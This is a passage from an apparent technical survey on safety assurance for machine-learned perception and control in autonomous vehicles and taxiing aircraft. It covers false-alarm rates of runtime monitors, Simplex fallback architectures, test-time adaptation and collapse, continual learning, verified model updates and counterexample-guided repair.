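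Results in two other papers look better. The consistency monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* caught 29 of 31 perception failures in 100 difficult scenarios and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary ones. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) tests failure monitors for learned robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movement. The monitors were trained on three of six tasks and also tested on the other three, for all 20 ways of dividing the tasks. Across 600 recorded runs, monitors that read the controller's internal values did best overall.

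Choosing a monitor from published scores alone is risky. Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting results across the literature and cited a comparison in which several methods performed poorly despite good results in their original papers.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one hour of driving in 1,000 is abnormal, and a monitor detects 95 percent of abnormal hours and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of normal ones. Over 100,000 hours, it detects 95 of the 100 abnormal hours and raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900. The share of real alarms is

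$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

Detecting more of the abnormal hours would barely help, because 91 percent of alarms would be false even if the monitor detected all 100. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would make about half the alarms real, and lowering it to 0.01 percent would make about 90 percent real.

Tests are seldom that detailed. By the $3/n$ rule, the 100 ordinary scenarios in *Taming Silent Failures* show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 3 percent. If the true rate were 3 percent and one scenario in 1,000 were abnormal, about 97 percent of the alarms from the paper's monitor would be false.

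*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of monitors for learned controllers, sets each monitor's threshold so that it detects 95 percent of anomalies, then scores it by how often it flags normal operation. A monitor that cannot distinguish anomalies from normal operation scores about 0.95. In the example above, a monitor needs a score of 0.001 for half its alarms to be real.

The time unit of a false-alarm rate matters as well. A monitor that checks ten frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a rate of 1 percent per frame would produce 360 false alarms an hour. Designers can require several failed checks in a row before the monitor raises an alarm. If each check wrongly fails 10 percent of the time and the errors are independent, three in a row will wrongly fail only 0.1 percent of the time. But real errors tend to persist, because whatever causes an error in one frame is usually still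 there in the next. For example, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows earlier methods marking tree trunks in forests as anomalies, an error that could recur for miles on a forest road.

How much false alarms matter depends on the fallback. A false alarm every 100 hours would annoy nobody if it made a car slow down slightly, but it would be dangerous if it made the car stop in a motorway lane.

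### What theory says about novelty detection

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to recognise unfamiliar data. They call the problem learnable if the algorithm's error approaches that of the best available rule as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

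A small example shows why this is impossible in general. Suppose inputs are numbers, and the training examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one future, the unfamiliar inputs all lie near 2, and the best rule accepts everything up to 1. In another, nine inputs out of ten are unfamiliar and lie between 0.5 and 1, and the best rule rejects everything above 0.5. The training data are identical in both futures, so an algorithm can't use them to determine which rule will be better. Any rule it learns will be far from the best in at least one future, and more training data of the same kind won't help.

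The two kinds of data overlap in this example, but Fang and colleagues prove that detection is also impossible to learn in some cases without overlap. For ordinary fully connected networks and data that don't overlap, they show that detection is learnable exactly when the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but learnability only describes what happens as the training set keeps growing, so it gives little assurance when there are far too many possible frames to list.

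Fang and colleagues' positive results include images whose subject and style both differ clearly from the training data. A horse on the road might qualify, but the LED bus doesn't. The bus also isn't unfamiliar by their definition, which covers only objects from classes absent in training. They conclude that engineers should design different detection methods for different situations rather than expect one method to work everywhere.

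Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find these results too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They relax the requirement that one amount of training data must suffice for every case, and several negative results then become positive. But an engineer still can't tell how much data is enough without knowing which case the car will meet.

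### The Simplex architecture

Since neither the learned component nor its novelty detector comes with a general guarantee, engineers have looked for designs that limit what an error can do. The best known is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. The approach is also called runtime assurance, and engineers have carried it into flight control and spacecraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts:

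- The primary controller performs well but lacks full verification. Here it is the learned component.
- The monitor watches for an imminent violation of a safety limit.
- The backup controller is simple, and engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
- The switch gives control to one controller or the other.

The switching rule needs a set $R$ of recoverable states, those from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. Before each step, the monitor computes every state the system could reach next under the learned controller's action. If all of them are in $R$, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

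The system stays safe because it starts in $R$, each permitted action leaves it in $R$, and the backup controller can keep it safe from any state in $R$. This proof does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its actions, so it holds even if that controller is badly trained or acts at random. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than making it fully verifiable.

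A provably safe backup controller may be difficult to create, and *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) presents a design that doesn't need one. The backup produces a complete plan for reaching safety, and the monitor checks that plan during operation. The learned controller may act only if a checked plan will still be available afterwards. If the next plan fails its check, the system carries out the last one that passed. In a simulation with 15 aircraft crossing a circle, all of them stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The monitor does more work than it would with a proven backup, and it needs an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

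### How early the switch must come

For a car approaching an obstacle, a state is recoverable if there is still room to stop. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $a$ travels $v^2/2a$ before it stops. If the fallback takes effect after a delay $t$, the car also travels $vt$ at its original speed, so the switch must come at a distance of at least

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + vt$$

Braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s (about 45 miles an hour), the car stops in $400/10 = 40$ metres. Half a second of delay adds 10 metres, so the switch must happen at least 50 metres before the obstacle. If it happened at 40 metres, the car would have only 30 metres to brake and would reach the obstacle at 10 m/s.

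The delay includes the time the monitor takes to decide. If it runs ten checks a second and waits for three to fail, it can add as much as 0.3 seconds, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 6 metres. Any measure that reduces false alarms by delaying the decision therefore means the car must switch to its safe state earlier or risk colliding at a higher speed.

The formula also depends on an assumption about road friction. If rain halves the available braking to 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 80 metres and the switch must happen at 90 metres. The monitor therefore has to use either a measured friction value or a pessimistic one.

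### Experiments with taxiing aircraft

Several research groups have tested these ideas on TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline using images from a wing-mounted camera. A controller steers the aircraft using that estimate. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 percent of more than 4,000 simulated runs without a monitor.

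*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins. Three monitors estimated the distance from the centreline without the neural network: one used GPS velocity, one used conventional edge detection in the camera image, and one used inertial sensors. The system used the estimate with the highest confidence and commanded normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, and driving slowly gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates before a stop becomes necessary.

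Collins then used a network that it had deliberately trained badly, on morning images only. The network had to steer the aircraft at four in the afternoon, when the shadows fall differently. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, which shows that the design can protect against a defective network, but Cofer gives no failure rates.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a simulated aircraft that taxied at about 5 m/s and had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline. One run in three had abnormal weather. At every one-second step, the controller planned both a normal path and a fallback path that braked to a stop on the runway. An autoencoder flagged unusual images, using an alarm threshold set from 100 calibration runs.

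Over 900 test runs, the rate of false triggers was close to zero, even when the permitted risk of missing a perception failure was as low as 5 percent. In more than 80 percent of the runs where the fallback triggered, the aircraft would have failed without it. The test runs came from the same mix as the calibration runs, so this is a good result for similar weather. The mix also contained far more abnormal runs than an airport would see. Even if none of the roughly 600 normal runs had produced a false trigger, the true rate could still be up to 0.5 percent by the $3/n$ rule. If only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, that rate would mean about five false triggers for every real one.

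*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes a detector trained to recognise images that would lead TaxiNet off the runway, such as those in which it mistook other markings for the centreline. For one test case, the researchers calculated that the aircraft would eventually fail from 25.75 percent of states without the detector and its fallback, and from 18.24 percent with them, so about seven in ten of the failure states remained.

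Unnecessary stops are a drawback of all these designs. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) give the taxiing system a performance goal of not stopping too often as well as a safety goal of staying within the allowed offset. Their monitor forecasts the probability that the aircraft will exceed that offset, so an odd shadow need not stop an aircraft that is well centred. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models a guard that aborts only after a set number of consecutive failed checks, and calculates the probabilities of aborting and of leaving the runway.

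### Stopping, asking for help and starting again

A taxiing aircraft can usually reach a safe state by stopping. For a car, the fallback is called a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and it brings the vehicle to a stable state where a crash is unlikely. Stopping in the lane is the simplest version and needs little knowledge of the surroundings. Pulling onto the shoulder is safer for other traffic, but the car has to find the shoulder, check that it is empty and steer there, possibly with the same perception system that has just failed.

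Ferreira and colleagues find a problem with each of the usual fallbacks. Emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway, where the drivers behind don't expect it. Handing control to a person can be hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction. They consider the design of better recovery procedures important and neglected.

Milder responses are often possible if the warning comes early. The National Academies committee recommends hedging against uncertainty. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should approach slowly and carefully, since the object may become recognisable at closer range. This delays the car by a few seconds, and it can still come to a full stop if necessary.

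A remote assistant can also advise the car, which still does the driving. But if the assistant takes ten seconds to answer, a car at 20 m/s travels 200 metres in the meantime, so the car must already be stopped or moving very slowly when it requests advice. Remote assistance therefore can't replace the fallback, but it can get a stopped car moving again.

The false alarm rate determines how many assistants are needed. If 1,000 cars each raise one false alarm per 100 hours, they make ten calls an hour, and at five minutes a call, one assistant could handle them on average. Assistants make mistakes too, as one did with a robotaxi in Austin, so a cautious design treats the assistant's answer as advice and keeps the monitor running.

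The system also needs a rule for returning control to the learned component. If it switched back as soon as the alarm stopped, a car near the threshold might alternate between braking and accelerating. Designers can avoid this with separate thresholds. In fog, the car might slow down when visibility drops below 60 metres and speed up only after visibility has stayed above 90 metres for a minute. The Collins system has a dedicated check that the network's input again resembles its training data before the aircraft recovers from a slow or halt command. Such a rule suits a temporary condition like fog, but after a stop for an LED bus, the clip may look normal again as soon as the bus is out of view, even though the detector is no better prepared for the next one.

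### Separating safety from usefulness

A cautious monitor can make a car tiresome to ride in. To address this, *Resilience Revisited* (Trapp, 2025) proposes dividing the work between two subsystems. The safety player serves only as the last line of defence. The counter-player makes the car useful and tries to drive so that the safety player rarely has to intervene. Because the counter-player is outside the safety-critical path, it may use cloud data or learned predictions of what other road users intend.

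Trapp argues that conservative monitors mix comfort with safety by basing the minimum distance on comfortable braking rather than on the braking that is physically possible. He gives stopping distances of 24.1 and 9.6 metres, which match stops from 50 kilometres an hour at 4 and 10 m/s². If the safety player needs only the shorter distance, the counter-player can slow down smoothly in the space between the two.

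The shorter figure leaves no margin. Half a second of delay adds about 7 metres at that speed, and few wet roads allow braking at 10 m/s². But the separation doesn't depend on these figures, and engineers can put whatever distance the road requires into the safety player.

Trapp also replaces the usual yes-or-no alarm with an alertness value between 0 and 1. The counter-player can respond to a rising value by slowing down or leaving more space, long before an emergency stop is needed. False alarms are then less disruptive, because a value of 0.4 may slow the car only slightly. Trapp adds that the counter-player must still be highly reliable. If it often brought the car close to danger, the final safeguard would be in constant use.

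### When the monitor and the fallback share the same perception

The strongest claim for runtime assurance is that only the monitor, the switch and the fallback have to be correct. Cofer says the network may still contain surprises, but the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. If this is true, the safety proof doesn't depend on the size of the network, and engineers can replace or retrain the network without repeating the proof.

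The claim is sound when the monitor can measure the state it protects. On the runway, GPS and inertial sensors measure the distance from the centreline, and neither depends on the camera image. Cofer still asks whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the learned component.

The proof of safety assumes that the monitor can correctly determine whether the system is in $R$, but it often can't when it relies on perception. Ferreira and colleagues note that traditional monitors assume that the estimate of the system's state is correct, and in a modern car that estimate comes from learned perception. If the network fails to detect a bus, the monitor calculates that the road ahead is clear, and the braking controller doesn't brake. The car drives past the bus even though every verified part works as specified.

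Duplicating a perception system helps only to the extent that the copies fail independently. Suppose two systems each miss one object in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, such as glare or a gap in shared training data, both fail about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. *GURU* cites experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures is software faults present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use diverse designs. Trapp shows a person detector backed by a second system that looks for body parts. The two use different methods, but if they rely on the same camera, a dirty lens can disable both.

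The car in the school-bus example can avoid part of this problem by slowing to walking pace beside any large stopped vehicle, because lidar and radar can detect such a vehicle without recognising it as a bus. However, the car would also slow down for every parked lorry, and engineers can relax the rule only once they have a detector that recognises the new lamps.

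## Adapting the model after conditions change

The car will keep slowing down beside parked lorries until engineers or the car itself change the detector. A system can adapt at three speeds:

| Adaptation | What changes | When it takes effect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | A few numbers that set the error margins | After each outcome | The correct answer, soon after the prediction |
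| Updating in use | Some or all of the weights | Within minutes or days | Unlabelled inputs, or a reward signal |
| Offline retraining | The weights, in a new release | After weeks or months | New labelled data and new verification |

Engineers can check a retrained model before any car uses it. Recalibration and updates made during use take effect while the car is driving, so engineers can check only the procedure that makes the changes beforehand.

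### Recalibrating after every outcome

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin around each new prediction, but its guarantee no longer holds when the distribution changes. A robust version exists, but it requires assuming a limit on the change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) removed the need for that limit by adjusting the margin after each outcome, depending on whether the outcome fell inside it.

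Suppose a network forecasts every two seconds how far away the vehicle ahead will be two seconds later. The system puts an interval around each forecast and should miss the true distance at a rate of $\alpha = 0.1$. It keeps a setting $\alpha_t$ and takes the margin from the $1-\alpha_t$ level of the ranking of past errors, so a lower setting gives a wider interval. When the true distance arrives, the system updates the setting:

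$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma = 0.005$, so each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005. If one interval in ten misses, the nine rises cancel the one fall. If thick fog makes every interval miss, the setting falls from 0.1 to below zero after 23 misses, and the interval then includes every possible distance.

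The guarantee comes from what happens at the two extremes. An interval that includes everything cannot miss, so a setting below zero has to rise again. A setting above 1 gives an empty interval, which has to miss, so the setting falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

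Because $\alpha_{T+1}$ cannot leave its range, the sum cannot grow large, and rearranging gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.005$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the right-hand side is $0.905/50$, or 1.8 percentage points. Over those 10,000 forecasts, between 8.2 and 11.8 percent of the intervals miss the true value, regardless of how the weather or traffic changes.

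Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility, aiming for 90 percent of intervals to be correct. With a fixed setting, the share of correct intervals strayed far from 90 percent over some two-year periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive version, the share varied no more than chance alone would produce. Of the 12 stocks they examined, they plotted four on which the fixed version clearly failed, and they report that the adaptive version performed well on all 12.

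### What a long-run average leaves out

A system could meet the 10 percent target with useless intervals, by giving an infinite interval nine times in ten and an empty one the tenth time. A larger step size improves the bound, to 0.19 points for $\gamma = 0.05$, but makes the intervals swing more between too wide and too narrow.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. It does not ensure coverage at any given moment. In the fog example, 23 misses take 46 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 920 metres. The interval widens after each miss and may start to cover the true distance much sooner, but no theorem establishes when this will happen.

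Meeting the overall target doesn't protect rare groups either. If 100 of the 10,000 forecasts concern electric scooters, all 100 could miss, and the total number of misses would still be on target if about 900 of the other forecasts missed.

The method also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. The National Academies committee notes that the actual paths of cars and pedestrians become available within a few seconds of a forecast. Systems can therefore recalibrate these forecasts during operation, and this takes little data because only a few numbers change. A lamp detector doesn't get correct answers this way. If it labels an LED bus "signals off", the car may never receive the correct label, or may receive it only weeks later from a person.

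Even when the answers arrive promptly, recalibration makes the system more cautious but does not improve the network. A perfectly recalibrated detector might report "signals on or off" for every LED bus, and the car would still have to slow down.

### Updating a network without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a network on unlabelled inputs while it is in operation. Its simplest form relies on batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales internal values using averages recorded in training. When fog lowers the contrast of images, for example, those averages no longer fit, and the network can replace them with averages from the images it now receives.

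A method called TENT also adjusts a small set of weights to make the network's predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to label $c$. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability. The hope is that changes which restore the network's confidence also restore its accuracy.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared these methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of tiny photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths. Each of the 75 combinations has 10,000 images. Average accuracy rose at every strength:

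| Strength of damage | No adaptation | New averages only | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Across all 75 conditions, TENT gained 13.3 points and the new averages alone gained 12.2, so most of the benefit did not require changing the weights. The gain was 26 to 28 points for image noise but only about 5 for weather, which matters more for driving.

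Each method also lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly slight changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus. The unadapted network already classified at least 90 percent of images correctly in those conditions. A car that adapted all the time could therefore become less accurate in light haze, which is far more common than thick fog.

EATA is more cautious and updates the weights only on images the network is already fairly certain about. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's own implementation, its accuracy differed by a mean of 0.09 points from that of using the new averages alone. The filter had removed nearly all the benefit and harm of updating the weights.

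For the LED bus, lowering the entropy could do harm. Suppose the detector gives the wrong answer, "signals off", a probability of 70 percent and "signals on" 30 percent. The easiest way to reduce the entropy is to raise the higher probability, so adaptation would increase confidence in the wrong answer. A monitor that flags low confidence would be less likely to catch the error.

### Collapse over long shifts

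TENT minimizes the entropy of a model's predictions, so a detector that outputs "no stopped school bus" with complete confidence for every clip gets the best possible score, zero. Networks that train on their own predictions can drift towards such a state because each mistake influences the next update. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes this as model collapse, in which a network predicts only a few classes for all inputs.

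They tested adaptation on long sequences of damaged photographs in which one kind of damage faded as another grew. These are the accuracies of a standard image network, ResNet-50, at three levels of difficulty:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| CMF | 49.3% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
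| ROID with resets at fixed intervals | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with resets when needed | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

CMF gained 15 points on the easy sequences and 24 on the medium ones, but did worse than the unadapted network on the hard ones. A developer who had tested it only on the easy and medium sequences would have had no warning of this. The same problem occurred on a vision transformer, a newer kind of network. REM, a 2025 method, had the best results on the easy and medium sequences but scored 11.0 percent on the hard ones, against 14.8 percent without adaptation.

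Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse in a continuous run of 256 batches of images. Lim and colleagues plot accuracy over as many as 110,000 batches, and their images have far more classes, so the 256-batch run does little to rule out collapse later.

The usual remedy is to periodically reset the network to its original weights. Resets at fixed intervals also discard what the network has usefully learned, and accuracy drops after each one. Lim and colleagues' method instead measures how concentrated the predictions are on a few classes and resets layers when this concentration rises above its recent average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to begin, and resets more layers when the concentration is higher.

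The comparison with a recent average matters because it is impossible to tell without labels whether skewed predictions are wrong. A school-bus detector that outputs "no stopped school bus" for six weeks during the summer holidays may be working correctly. In the experiments, unnecessary resets did little harm, and allowing more of them improved accuracy.

The method with the best hard-level score still gets almost four in five images wrong. Lim and colleagues also tuned their method on a small held-out part of the hard benchmark, which may improve its score there.

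### Controllers that learn from reward

A learned controller has better information than a detector without labels, because its reward shows when its actions stop working. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, argue that learning during operation is the only workable statistical approach to rare disruptions that nobody anticipated. They prove that such events add almost nothing to the average loss that ordinary training minimises, and engineers cannot add training examples of events they have not imagined.

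A controller might need to learn in operation for that reason, but it may not succeed. In *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) tested two standard methods, DQN and PPO, in a simple grid world. DQN learns the value of each possible action, while PPO adjusts the policy directly in limited steps. Green items added a point and red ones subtracted a point.

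When the researchers reversed these rewards, DQN failed whether the change was sudden or gradual. PPO recovered, most easily from gradual changes. But PPO failed completely when they swapped the colours of the items and the background, even though it could learn either colour scheme separately. It recovered at once when the old colours returned, so it had retained the old task but failed to learn the new one.

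PPO recovered from the colour swap when Steinparz and colleagues added a reward for observations that the system predicted badly. This surprise bonus had a weight of 85 percent, and the reward for the items had the remaining 15 percent. A car that sought out surprises would put people at risk, although the same behaviour is harmless in a grid world.

Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, studied a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk to a target. They disabled one leg or moved the targets to a new area. PPO collected a batch of experience before each update, while the streaming methods updated after every step and limited the size of each change. The table gives the share of successful attempts, first at the best moment after the change and then on average:

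| Method | Disabled leg: best | Disabled leg: average | Moved targets: best | Moved targets: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further learning | 6% | – | 0% | – |
| PPO in batches | 41% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| Streaming | 97% | 75% | 66% | 18% |
| Streaming with layer normalisation | 86% | 54% | 85% | 44% |

Layer normalisation rescales the values inside the network for each input, which helps keep learning stable. The streaming results are much better than PPO's and are the strongest evidence here for learning while the model is in use.

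The best scores overstate performance, though, because each is the highest of about 150 measurements over 1.5 million steps. At 20 steps a second, these would take 21 hours, and the robot would fail often. On a cube-pushing task, the best streaming method reached 78 percent and then declined to about 20 percent. A humanoid robot with impaired joints successfully carried a box at most 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent without further learning. All of these tests took place in simulation, where falls do no damage.

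### Forgetting and losing the ability to learn

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for old and new tasks. If engineers retrained the school-bus detector only on buses with LED lamps, the loss would not penalize new errors on buses with round lamps.

The most direct remedy is to mix old examples with new ones. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, describe this as the practice for both online and offline retraining. Another remedy penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old data:

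$$\text{loss on new data} + \lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

$F_i$ estimates how much the old performance depended on weight $i$. A large $\lambda$ protects the old skills but limits how much the model can learn. Neither remedy guarantees that the model will keep its old performance.

After enough changes, a network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn anything new. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports an experiment in which networks tracked a slowly changing relation between numbers. Their error was low at first but then rose, in some cases until they did no better than a linear model. One cause is that a ReLU can start to output zero for every input, and training then no longer changes its incoming weights.

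*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows the same problem in two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Replacing each ReLU with a version that responds to both positive and negative values reduced the loss of plasticity, but new learning still interfered with earlier learning.

*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found that plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn, is pervasive under changing conditions in methods like PPO, which learn from the current policy's own experience. Some remedies developed for other settings did worse than no remedy, but a class of "regenerative" methods helped consistently. Even if a test shows that a car's model adapts in its first year, it therefore doesn't show that the model will still adapt in its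 fifth.

### Updates that break cases that worked

Retraining offline with all the old data avoids the worst forgetting, but it can still cause regressions, which are errors on inputs that the previous version handled correctly. Picardi and colleagues warn that engineers may be unable to predict how even small changes to the training data will affect a model.

Suppose the old school-bus detector is wrong on 240 of the 20,000 test clips and the retrained one on 200, so the overall error rate falls from 1.2 to 1.0 percent. The new detector might have corrected 150 of the old mistakes and made 110 new ones. If most of the new mistakes involve buses at dusk, the car has become more dangerous on winter afternoons despite the lower error rate.

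Engineers can find these cases by comparing the two versions clip by clip and investigating every clip that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. If they find none, that result has the same limits as any other clean result on those clips.

An update can also disable a safeguard without changing any labels. Retraining changes the network's internal features, so a novelty detector that relies on them may flag almost every clip or almost none at its old threshold. Engineers have to recalibrate and retest the detector along with the network.

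### Verified or up to date

Verification applies to one set of weights, so a model that adapts is no longer the one that engineers verified. If the model stays fixed, the evidence still applies to it but may describe operating conditions that no longer exist. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes this dilemma as a central obstacle to deploying learning systems safely.

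One approach is to verify a whole region of weights in advance. Suppose a controller with one weight steers by $w$ degrees per metre of offset, and at an offset of 0.4 metres it must steer by between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees. Every $w$ from 3.75 to 6.25 meets that requirement. If later training produces a weight of 7, the system uses 6.25 instead.

For a real network, the region is a box with a permitted range for each weight. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a large box and compute a bound on how poorly the network can perform on the old task while its weights stay inside. The guarantee holds for any update within the box, whatever data or training method produces it. In their tests on small image collections and on text classifiers, the method matched or beat established ways of avoiding forgetting.

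The guarantee has limits that matter for the school-bus detector:

- It protects performance on the old data and does not promise that the network will learn anything new. An update that changes nothing would qualify.
- If the law began to require drivers to stop for amber lamps, the guarantee would preserve the old answer, which would now be wrong.
- The bounds become loose in deep networks, and the early layers may end up almost frozen. If those layers never learned to represent lamp shape, changes to later layers may not be enough.

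The sample size limits it as well. One of their formulas adds an allowance of $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2N)}$ when estimating an error rate from $N$ examples with 95 percent confidence. The allowance is 0.87 percentage points for 20,000 clips. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 percent would take about 1.5 million clips, even if the bound showed no errors on any of them.

Supporters of adaptation can also point to the Simplex architecture, in which a fixed monitor and a fixed fallback limit what a learned component can do. The component could then keep adapting, as long as the monitor does not depend on the component to detect danger.

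The case for frozen models depends on releasing new ones often. Engineers collect the failures, retrain offline, verify the new weights and freeze them again. Picardi and colleagues say that current practice would require a full safety reassessment after each retraining. They propose first asking whether an operating restriction would solve the problem without a new model, and reassessing only the parts of the safety argument that a change could have affected. The proposal is a concept without measured savings, and it depends on experts correctly judging which parts a change leaves unaffected.

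Shadow testing can provide more evidence about a new detector before it controls the car. The new detector runs in the cars while the old one still guides the driving, as in Tesla's data engine. If the two detectors label 1 percent of a million clips differently, people need to review only those 10,000 clips. This review will miss clips on which both detectors make the same mistake, so people should also check a random sample of the clips with matching labels.

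Shadow testing is less informative for a controller. If the new controller would have braked earlier, the cameras record only what happened after the old one braked late. Engineers can compare the two actions, but they cannot see the situations that the new controller would have created. To see those, they need simulation, a test track or a limited release.

Rollback means returning to the previous release when a new one performs worse. Engineers can limit the damage by first sending an update to ten cars in a fleet of 1,000. A regression then affects only one car in a hundred, but ten cars take a hundred times as long as the whole fleet to collect the same amount of evidence. Rollback only fixes faults that the update introduced, so if the old detector fails on LED buses, returning to it brings those failures back.

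For a safety-critical detector, the evidence favours freezing the model and releasing new versions often over changing the weights while the vehicle is on the road. Test-time adaptation produces real gains, but it can collapse without warning, and there are no correct labels with which to detect the failure. Recalibration is easier to justify for forecasts of movement because their outcomes are known within seconds, as long as nobody treats the long-run average as a guarantee about the next forecast. Controllers that learn are promising where a robot can fail safely while it practises.

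A frozen model can't adapt to new conditions until the next release. If the fleet encounters 30 LED buses a day and a new release takes six weeks, there will be 1,260 encounters before the old detector is replaced, and the fallback has to work every time. Releasing faster shortens the wait but leaves less time to find regressions, including those introduced when engineers fix specific counterexamples.

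## Whether a cycle of finding and repairing failures ends

A mitigation cycle is one round of finding a failure, changing the model, checking the change and releasing it. After the LED buses, the school-bus engineers might fix a failure in fog and then one in low sun, and they would like to know whether the rounds ever stop. "Convergence" can mean either that the cycles terminate, with no failure left to find, or that the rate of remaining failures falls below a target. Termination is the stronger result, and researchers have studied it mathematically for counterexample-guided repair, an automated version of the cycle.

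### The repair loop

Boetius and colleagues treat repair as an optimisation problem. Let $J(\theta)$ measure how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does its ordinary job, for example by its training loss or by how far the weights have moved from the original ones. The task is to

$$\text{minimise } J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s\big(f_\theta(x)\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

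Here $s$ is the satisfaction function, which is negative when the output is unacceptable. The input set $\mathcal{X}$ is usually infinite, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. The loop works with a short list of them and extends it when necessary:

1. Choose weights that make $J$ as small as possible while giving an acceptable output for every counterexample on the list. The list starts empty.
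2. Run a verifier to look for an input in $\mathcal{X}$ that violates the property.
3. If there is none, stop. Otherwise, add the input to the list and go back to step 1.

The engineers have to keep old counterexamples on the list. Otherwise, a repair for buses at dusk could undo an earlier repair for buses at noon, and the loop could alternate between the two repairs forever.

If the loop stops, the network satisfies the property on the whole input set, because a verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists. The repaired network also has the lowest $J$ of any network that satisfies the property. The list contains only some of the constraints, so a network that meets all of them can't have a lower $J$ than the best network for the list. If the training in step 1 finds only a local optimum, the repaired network is optimal only among networks with similar weights. These results assume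 that the loop stops and don't prove that it will.

### Models for which the loop must end

Boetius and colleagues prove termination for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If the property is also linear, changing one input changes the satisfaction function at a constant rate. When the input set is a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each input, a worst case therefore always lies at a corner of the box.

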